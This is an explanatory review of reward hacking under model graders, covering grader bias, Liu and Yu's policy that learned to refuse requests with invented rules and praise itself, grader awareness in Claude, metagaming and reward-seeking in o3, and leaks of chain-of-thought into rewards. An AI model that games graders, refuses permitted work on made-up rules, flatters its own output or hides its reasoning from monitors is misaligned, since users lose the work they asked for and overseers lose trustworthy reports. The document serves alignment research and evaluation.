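A policy can earn a higher grade by writing better answers or by writing answers that the grader overrates. Reinforcement learning strengthens both, because the update depends only on the grade. A grader's mistakes may matter little at first, but as training continues, the policy writes more of the kinds of answers that the grader overrates.

### How the score and the quality come apart

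*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a model judge's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

The policy can learn to exploit the grader's bias, but not its random noise, because bias depends on features the policy can supply, such as length or confident statements that the answer is correct.

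Suppose the policy writes a correct median function and can add comments to the code. The first few comments help a reader and later ones get in the way, so a function with $n$ comments has a true quality of $0.60 + 0.06n - 0.01n^2$. The grader treats comments as a sign of care and adds 0.06 too much for each one.

| Comments | True quality | Grader's excess | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
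| 3 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The score and the quality both rise as the number of comments increases to three. From three to six comments, the score rises another 0.09 while the quality falls by 0.09. Training settles on six comments because the score is highest there, but the resulting function is no better than the one it started from.

Testing the grader before training might not reveal its bias. If the untrained policy never wrote more than three comments, the grader would rank every pair of its answers correctly. The bias does harm only after training leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the test.

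*RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues measured the same effect with reward models in 2023. Beyond a certain point, further training against one reward model lowered the score from a second, "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality.

### Tracking both during training

Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they usually use a stronger judge's scores instead. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger model from a different family. The paper treats it as a sign of reward hacking when one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because a second judge that was merely stricter would give scores that were lower by a constant amount, and the two curves would move together.

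Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind at Meta and Yale, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, then used each judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. As the policies trained, both their judge and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

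The first group of judges gave scores without reasoning first. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from these judges, while their scores from the gold standard peaked and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, although larger ones delayed the fall. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judges rubrics written by the gold standard.

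Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. When these judges had learned from the gold standard's reasoning, the policies' scores from the gold standard kept rising, and rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and praise its own response. The gold standard's instructions already included a warning against manipulative answers, and stronger warnings didn't help.

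| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard before policy training | Policy's later score from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by the gold standard | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose, through deceptive answers |

The last two judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well (100 would be perfect agreement), yet the policies trained against them had opposite results. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a policy trains against it.

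The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1 compares answers in the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A developer who looked only at the gold standard and this benchmark would have concluded that training had gone very well.

Training with an incomplete rubric can lower a model's overall quality even when the grader is accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trained policies beat their starting models when judges used the rubrics, but lost to them when similar judges rated overall quality without rubrics, including precision, relevance and conciseness. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a scale of 1 to 7 after training with a weak grader, and by 0.95 after training with a strong one. The stronger grader removed more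 than half of the decline, and the rest probably came largely from what the rubrics left out.

Developers can try to close such gaps before training by repairing faulty rubrics, as *RubricArmor* does. Rubric Dropout instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list the policy trains against keeps changing.

### Grader awareness in Claude

A policy can exploit a grader's bias without representing the grader. In the example with comments, it only has to write more comments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 investigates whether a model also learns that a grader exists and adapts its work to suit that grader.

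The researchers studied coding tasks from training, using a different version of the model than the one that became Mythos 5. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's output in each episode and applied a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. A Claude model then read any descriptions that mentioned grading, together with the surrounding text. It classed the studied model's awareness of grading as nominal if that model merely registered that a grader existed, and as exploitative if it was considering how the grader would see its actions.

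Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by how easily a policy might exploit a model grader. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind appeared almost only there. The model hardly ever mentioned the grader in its written reasoning.

An episode from separate monitoring of Mythos 5 illustrates the exploitative kind. A coding agent found the finished solution in a project's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. It followed the solution and explained its choice as ordinary engineering. The tool's description of the agent's internal activity at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice".

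These descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details, so Anthropic ran a second check. It recorded the model's internal activity on the words "The Assistant is writing code", then on versions which added that the code would be graded or that the assistant was exploiting a model judge. It used the difference in activity as a pattern to look for elsewhere. The pattern was stronger in the high-risk environments, and strongest in the episodes the first method had flagged. A third method, which searches for individual concepts inside the model, did not detect grader awareness.

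In the high-risk environments, both kinds of awareness increased during training, but nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also raised more flags over time, mostly for references to instructions that didn't exist, but it caught far fewer episodes.

To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the pattern while the model worked, a technique called steering. Three habits became less common:

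- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behaviour fell too, and it fell furthest when the researchers suppressed the pattern for exploiting a model judge through style. The graders had apparently been rewarding these habits. Steering mostly didn't change the content of the code, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. They didn't test whether strengthening the pattern would increase cheating.

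Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model, so some of what the graders rewarded may not carry over to real work. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward declined, but awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic concluded that the results were no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that it should keep monitoring grader awareness.

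### Metagaming and reward-seeking at OpenAI

OpenAI has studied a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is dealing with, whether or not it is right about them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this habit through part of the training of o3, a 2025 reasoning model, before the model had any safety training.

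Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. Metagaming overall rose on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. Metagaming increased even though successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training.

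Later safety training had very different effects from one test to another.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – |
| Answering questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Keeping honest records under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

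Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing about it. Their method counts only written reasoning, and nearly all the awareness that Anthropic found was unwritten. The same limit applies to their figures from real use. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

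A model might also reason about its grader and then ignore it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore measured whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

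$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{grader likes comprehensions}} - \text{rate}_{\text{grader likes loops}},$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses comprehensions instead of loops. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

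A model that had read only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumed users liked them too. Making the grader's preference conflict with another authority's rules out this simpler explanation.

The gap tended to grow over o3's reinforcement learning, again before safety training. The gaps stayed small when the researchers set two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other. Late in training, whether the model broke a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task also depended much more on which behaviour it had learned graders reward.

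To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The average gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version, so the measure responds to a known difference in training. However, the o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model and may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

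Anthropic's evidence points in a similar direction but is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, and note that awareness is not the same as reward-seeking. *anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) says that by September 2026 Anthropic had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models.

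### When graders saw the private reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers try to hide the chain of thought from graders, because a grader that lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating may teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders in some of its training runs had seen the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, and the largest share of samples for any model was reportedly under 3.8%. OpenAI found the problem after building software to detect such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes three kinds of evidence that OpenAI gathered:

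- Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two of the latter agreed when their prompts differed slightly.
- A score for how well monitors can use the reasoning to detect bad behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, various amounts of training failed to change the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model.

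OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

These tests could still miss rare effects. If graders with slightly different prompts disagree 3% of the time, the first comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of verdicts. Redwood also imagines a model that mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the episodes where graders see its reasoning, and loses reward each time. Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so the model would be penalized in 15 of every million episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The reviewer argues that training runs are now so large that even such weak pressure might teach a model to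 stop mentioning the goal, without changing its monitoring score. He estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

Anthropic has had more incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of how many of its training episodes had leaked reasoning into the reward.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
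| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic thought it had removed almost every source of leakage, but then found more. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, the company treats the 2.7% as a lower bound and aims for less than 0.1% with new controls. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged monitoring of Mythos Preview's reasoning, while OpenAI did not find this for its own models. But Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

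Redwood had already criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, when its estimate for Mythos Preview was about 8%. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had also had an earlier, much smaller leak, which Redwood thought should have prompted Anthropic to change its procedures. The post praised OpenAI, which had not yet disclosed its own error, for apparently avoiding the mistake.

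Redwood argued that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the leak. At a leakage rate of 8%, such a sample would miss the leak only about once in 4,000 attempts. The chance of missing it rises to about 6% at the 2.7% rate estimated for Mythos 5, and to about 76% at the 0.27% rate for Opus 4.8. Small leaks therefore need an automatic test. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes.

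Preventing all accidental grading of a model's reasoning wouldn't guarantee that the reasoning is candid. In its review of OpenAI's incident, Redwood points out that training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and that new models may inherit habits from older models' outputs. Either effect might be larger than the effect of the accidental grading.

### What human raters would also have caused

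A policy can over-optimise for human ratings as well as for a model judge's. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and the policy learned to give them. A policy trained on the ratings of people who like long, well-commented code will probably write too many comments.

But some errors are much more likely with a model grader. A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal based on an invented rule would be unlikely to give it 9 out of 9, as Liu, Yu and colleagues realised once they read the answers. Subtler faults are harder to attribute to model grading because people miss them too. Human raters might also have been pleased to read that Claude had followed their instructions, so it isn't clear that model grading produced the three habits that steering reduced.

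Metagaming and reward-seeking are even harder to attribute to model graders. The reasoning Schoen and Nitishinskaya collected concerns hidden tests and monitors as well as model judges. Some of the invented documents Højmark and colleagues used were about graders for verifiable rewards, and such graders are often ordinary programs. The studies suggest that models become sensitive to whatever sets the reward, but none trained a comparable policy on human ratings to test whether it would become less sensitive.

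Human raters who saw a model's chain of thought could also have taught it to hide its intentions, by marking down reasoning they disliked. However, they might have asked why the model's private reasoning was on their screen. The model graders had no instruction to report it, and the error behind the Mythos Preview leak had already affected two other models before Anthropic noticed.

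## Measuring whether assistance improves labels

Researchers use four measures to tell whether labels improve when a developer shows raters critiques or pre-labels, or replaces the raters with a model.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | Two sets of labels for the same items | Mistakes that both sets share |
| Accuracy on items with known answers | Labels and an answer key | Matters of taste, which have no key; mistakes in the key |
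| Accuracy of a reward model trained on the labels | The reward model's choices and a held-out set of labels | Faults that appear only when a policy trains against the reward model |
| Quality of the final policy | Answers from policies trained on different labels | Which labels made the difference; faults that the judges overlook |

Two raters can agree and both be wrong, for example when both prefer a tidy median function with a bug that a unit test would catch. Training a policy is the most complete check, but it is expensive, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the result as a delayed and noisy guide to any one annotator's work.

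### Why agreement misleads

Suppose a person picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, a model does so with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If a person is right on 80% of pairs and a model on 90%, both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. A developer who treats the person's labels as the truth would conclude that the model is wrong on 26% of pairs, when it is wrong on 10%.

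A person who is never wrong and a model that is right 74% of the time would also agree 74% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know how accurate the person is, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the estimate of the model's accuracy. With 74% agreement, the formula puts the model's accuracy at 84% if the person is right 85% of the time, and at 98% if the person is right 75% of the time.

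Two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of pairs, so each would agree more with a more accurate model than with the other person. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports this pattern. Six people classified 1,150 web documents, and each agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. The models may have been more accurate than the people, but agreement alone can't confirm that.

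Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the human labels. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The model that agreed with one person on 74% of pairs agrees with the majority on 82%, though its labels are the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same effect in real data. Comparing models with the human majority instead of individual people raised agreement by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper warns that a majority vote can also override a defensible minority reading.

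On items that most raters get wrong, a more accurate model agrees with raters less often. If seven in ten raters miss the bug in the median function, a model that always finds it agrees with a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time, while a model that always misses it agrees 70% of the time.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement more fairly, by testing whether a model fits into a group of human raters as well as another person would. The software draws several human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement within the group before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if human agreement in a sample is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed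 group must stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and in 47% when each used the best of five prompting methods. Results depended heavily on the dataset, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. The test often needed only about 100 items, so repeating it takes little work.

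The test measures whether a model preserves the judgments human raters share, which can include mistakes. A model that found a bug most raters miss would lower the group's agreement on that pair.

### How shared mistakes raise agreement

The formula assumes that the person and the model make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, they agree more often, but neither becomes more accurate. The table holds the person's accuracy at 80% and the model's at 90%.

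| Share of the model's mistakes that the person also makes | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent mistakes) | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 90% |

If $c$ is the extra probability that both are wrong, the probability that both are right also rises by $c$, so agreement rises by $2c$. This makes agreement an especially poor measure of assistance, because raters who see a model's verdict tend to copy some of its mistakes.

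Models also share mistakes with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs with trusted labels. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The majority verdict of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time. The majority verdict of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, so voting added very little. On 300 pairs about safety, the models' average accuracy was 71%, and their majority verdict was right 68% of the time.

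To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models $\rho$ was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 judges. Ten weaker open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

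Ignoring these correlations can make a small difference look conclusive. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on one pair are not independent. In one category of questions, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant result in 79% of resampled tests, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. In mathematics, the two methods almost always gave the same result.

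Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. The error correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. The problem also occurs across different types of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and judges built specifically for making decisions agreed more with each other than with the reference labels.

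Some of the apparent correlation could come from wrong reference labels, because when a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly seem to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation among the ten weaker judges hardly changed. A few wrong labels would matter more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

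### When the answer key is wrong

Accuracy on known answers is a better measure than agreement, provided the answers are correct. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts used to produce the benchmark's answer key, and ordinary code had done the arithmetic.

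The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times without seeing the original, and generally kept an answer when at least four runs agreed. They estimated that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions and agreed with the original answer on 20% and the new answer on 74%. Grading against the original answers had made leading models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they were.

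Ye and colleagues also tested whether the mistakes affected training. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. Both began at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 questions. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%, a gap of about seven questions. The researchers had picked those questions because their original and new answers differed, so the effect on ordinary questions should be smaller. On other medical tests, the second copy led by about one point.

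This is good evidence that more accurate labels produce a better policy, at least when the labels are used directly as the reward. It doesn't compare human and AI labels, because models produced both answer keys.

### What a reward model's accuracy leaves out

Researchers can train one reward model on each set of labels and see which better predicts new human choices. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023, then trained a policy with each reward model and had people judge the results.

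| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | People's verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Tied: each won 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Tied: the AI-label policy won 52% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of the AI-label policy's answers were harmless, against 76% |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, but their policies were never better. One likely reason is that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well by learning those annotators' habits.

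Reward model accuracy also ranked two sets of AI labels in the wrong order. Labels from a basic prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, while labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74.2%. But people preferred the policy trained on the labels from the detailed prompt.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI found a related problem with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. As reward models' scores rose from about 80 to above 90, their performance on other tests did not consistently improve. A reward model's effect also depends on the policy it is used to train. When the team trained two policies with an older Skywork reward model, the average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 45.9 for a Qwen model but fell from 33.2 to 31.6 for a Llama model. A newer reward model improved both, to 52.3 for Qwen and 40.9 for Llama.

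Despite those limits, Skywork's data is some of the better recent evidence that human labels still add something. Filtering new preference pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. In a longer experiment, eight rounds of filtering with human guidance brought the score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 for filtering by models alone. The annotators had help from models, so these results compare model-assisted people with models alone.

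### Policies trained on human and AI labels

*RLTHF* (2025), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, reports a more recent comparison of trained policies. It used Anthropic's dialogue data and a set of summaries of Reddit posts, which were also Lee and colleagues' main sources. GPT-4o labelled one copy of each dataset, and another copy kept its human labels. The researchers trained a policy on each copy with direct preference optimisation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's outputs with those of the model before this training.

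On summaries, training on human labels and training on GPT-4o's labels worked nearly equally well. The policy trained on human labels won 60.2% of comparisons, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 59.2%. On dialogue, the policy trained on human labels won 55.7%, while the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%, so training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement.

The older trial was more favourable to AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 policies on labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2 model. For each of about 2,000 requests, three raters ranked several answers without ties. For summaries, raters preferred the human-label policy to the supervised baseline 73% of the time, and the AI-label policy to the same baseline 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. The difference between human and AI labels was not statistically significant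 on either task.

In the harmlessness test, raters judged each answer separately instead of ranking the answers. The AI-label policy did clearly better, but a refusal can be harmless without being useful, so the 88% result doesn't show that its answers were better overall.

The later trial had the stronger labelling model but the worse result for AI labels on dialogue, so a stronger model doesn't explain why the two trials disagree. They also differed in their training methods, dialogue mixtures and judges, any of which could be responsible.

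A side experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that a tie between two policies is weak evidence that their labels were equally good. When the smallest PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. The resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the better labels, and the difference was not significant. A reward model can average out many random mistakes, which may be why the worse labels affected the policy so little.

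All these trials comparing human and AI labels used English text, and a search found no comparable multilingual trials. In medicine, the experiment by Ye and colleagues had no human-label group. Lambert notes that no study has determined the best balance of human and AI labels across all domains.

### Sending only some labels to people

Developers can combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, but the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone. Later researchers have tried to work out which examples most need a human label.

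Lambert cites *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) and the RLTHF study for the finding that the best mixtures send difficult pairs to people and most of the rest to a model. The two use separate methods. RLTHF's works in repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and run it on the same pairs.
3. They sort the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer that GPT-4o preferred.
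4. People label pairs near the bottom of the list, where the reward model sees little difference or prefers the other answer. Software reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the pairs from higher in the list.

The method is better at finding a model's occasional mistakes than its consistent ones. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers working code but chose the tidy median function with the bug. A reward model trained on all of GPT-4o's labels may score the working function higher, which moves that pair far enough down the list for a person to see it. But if GPT-4o prefers tidy code every time, the reward model learns the same preference, so the pair stays near the top and nobody checks it.

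After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. People had supplied 6% of the labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries. The table shows how often each policy beat the model it started from.

| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries | Summaries, with GPT-4o mini as the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Model, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
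| Model, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Random checking helps little because a small audit finds few of the mistakes. The selected labels can help more because the reward model generalizes from them to similar pairs, but they also need the extra weight and the filtering. After five rounds on dialogue, the full method had raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%, compared with 75.8% without the extra weight and filtering.

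The selected mixture even beat the all-human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise and bias in the human labels, which their filtering partly removed. However, their accuracy figures may not carry over to other data. Their final dialogue reward model matched human labels 91.8% of the time, while Lee and colleagues' best one reached 76.0% on data from the same source. The two teams probably prepared the data differently.

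### Who judged the policies

A model judge may favour a policy trained on a model's labels, because the labeller and the judge may overrate the same things, such as heavily commented code. A policy trained on human labels could then lose the comparison even if it writes better functions.

In the RLTHF study, Claude judged the policies and GPT models supplied the AI labels. Using different models reduces the risk that the judge favors policies trained on AI labels, but doesn't remove it. Such a bias would have helped the policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels, so that policy's poor result on dialogue is fairly convincing. The better result for mixed labels than for human labels is less convincing, because a model supplied most of the mixed labels.

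The older trial by Lee and colleagues is more trustworthy in this respect because its judges were human, though a language model helped choose which version of each policy they saw. Human judges have weaknesses too, since raters who miss the bug in the median function when they label will probably miss it again when they compare finished policies.

Model and human judges can agree on which policy is better but disagree on how often it wins. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compared a trained policy with its starting model on 150 pairs of answers. The majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of pairs and the starting model in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of pairs according to the models and 85% according to the people, so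 the win rates differed mostly because people called more ties. The human judges were not experts and may have missed some real differences.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) similarly found that people and a model judge agreed on which policy was better. Using 250 pairs of answers, four people compared policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, with policies trained on the original or random labels. They favoured the same policy as the model judge in all six comparisons. The probe's labels beat the original ones with one training method but did worse with another.

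Repeating every comparison in that study with human judges would have taken about 20,000 judgements. Researchers who use AI labels to save on human work therefore have a strong incentive to use AI judges as well.

### Evidence from production

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published a before-and-after measure of assisted labelling from its own production pipeline. OpenAI has published two experiments that come fairly close. Its study of CriticGPT used contractors from its production pool but compared critiques rather than trained policies. Its work on rule-based rewards compared a policy trained on human safety labels with one trained using a model grader, but in a separate experiment that did not measure what changed when OpenAI adopted the method.

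The most direct test would be to compare policies trained with and without critiques, which OpenAI had found too expensive. Outsiders can't reconstruct this comparison from released models, because they don't know which labels came from people. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He notes that leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to publish the comparison.

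## What closed developers have disclosed

Closed developers sell access to their models without releasing the weights or the training data. Outsiders can't inspect the labels, so they depend on four kinds of evidence about who or what gives them:

- production statements, in which a developer describes how it trained a named model that it has released
- research papers, which set out a method and sometimes a plan to use it
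- incident reports, in which a developer explains a mistake and reveals a practice in doing so
- workers' testimony, including instructions that workers have leaked

A developer's statement that it used a method in production is the best evidence that it did, but the developer also decides what to leave out. A stated plan is weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its labelling, but outsiders still don't know whether it finished doing so. Incident reports are hard to dismiss because a company gains little by inventing a mistake, but they cover only the part of training that went wrong.

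Data workers know what their employers asked them to do, but they rarely know how their labels were used or which models were trained on them. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers complain of time pressure, inadequate training and unclear measures of their performance. Such conditions could easily lower the quality of their labels.

### Anthropic's system cards

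Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages, which include one short paragraph on post-training and another on contractors.

The contractors work through outside platforms and help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection produces preference labels, but the card doesn't specify how many of them people supplied. Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad answers. The card also doesn't specify whether the results of adversarial testing and safety evaluation go into training or only into a report on the finished model.

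Earlier cards named more of the methods. The Claude 3 model card of March 2024 listed labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data, and described the use of Constitutional AI. The Claude 4 card of May 2025 still listed contractors' data, and named human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits as techniques. The Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 named reinforcement learning from both human feedback and AI feedback.

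The September 2026 card names neither. It describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to give the model the values in Claude's constitution, a public document about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as data sources. Contractors' labels may be among the private datasets, but the card no longer lists them separately.

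The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appears to keep this wording. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's training section and those of previous cards. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview and July card for Claude Opus 5 also each have one section on the training process and another on crowd workers.

The paragraph about preference selection is still there, so the shorter description doesn't show that models have replaced the contractors. But it gives less information about the mixture of human and AI feedback than the Claude 4 card did. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 release, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose.

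### Models that generate and monitor Anthropic's training data

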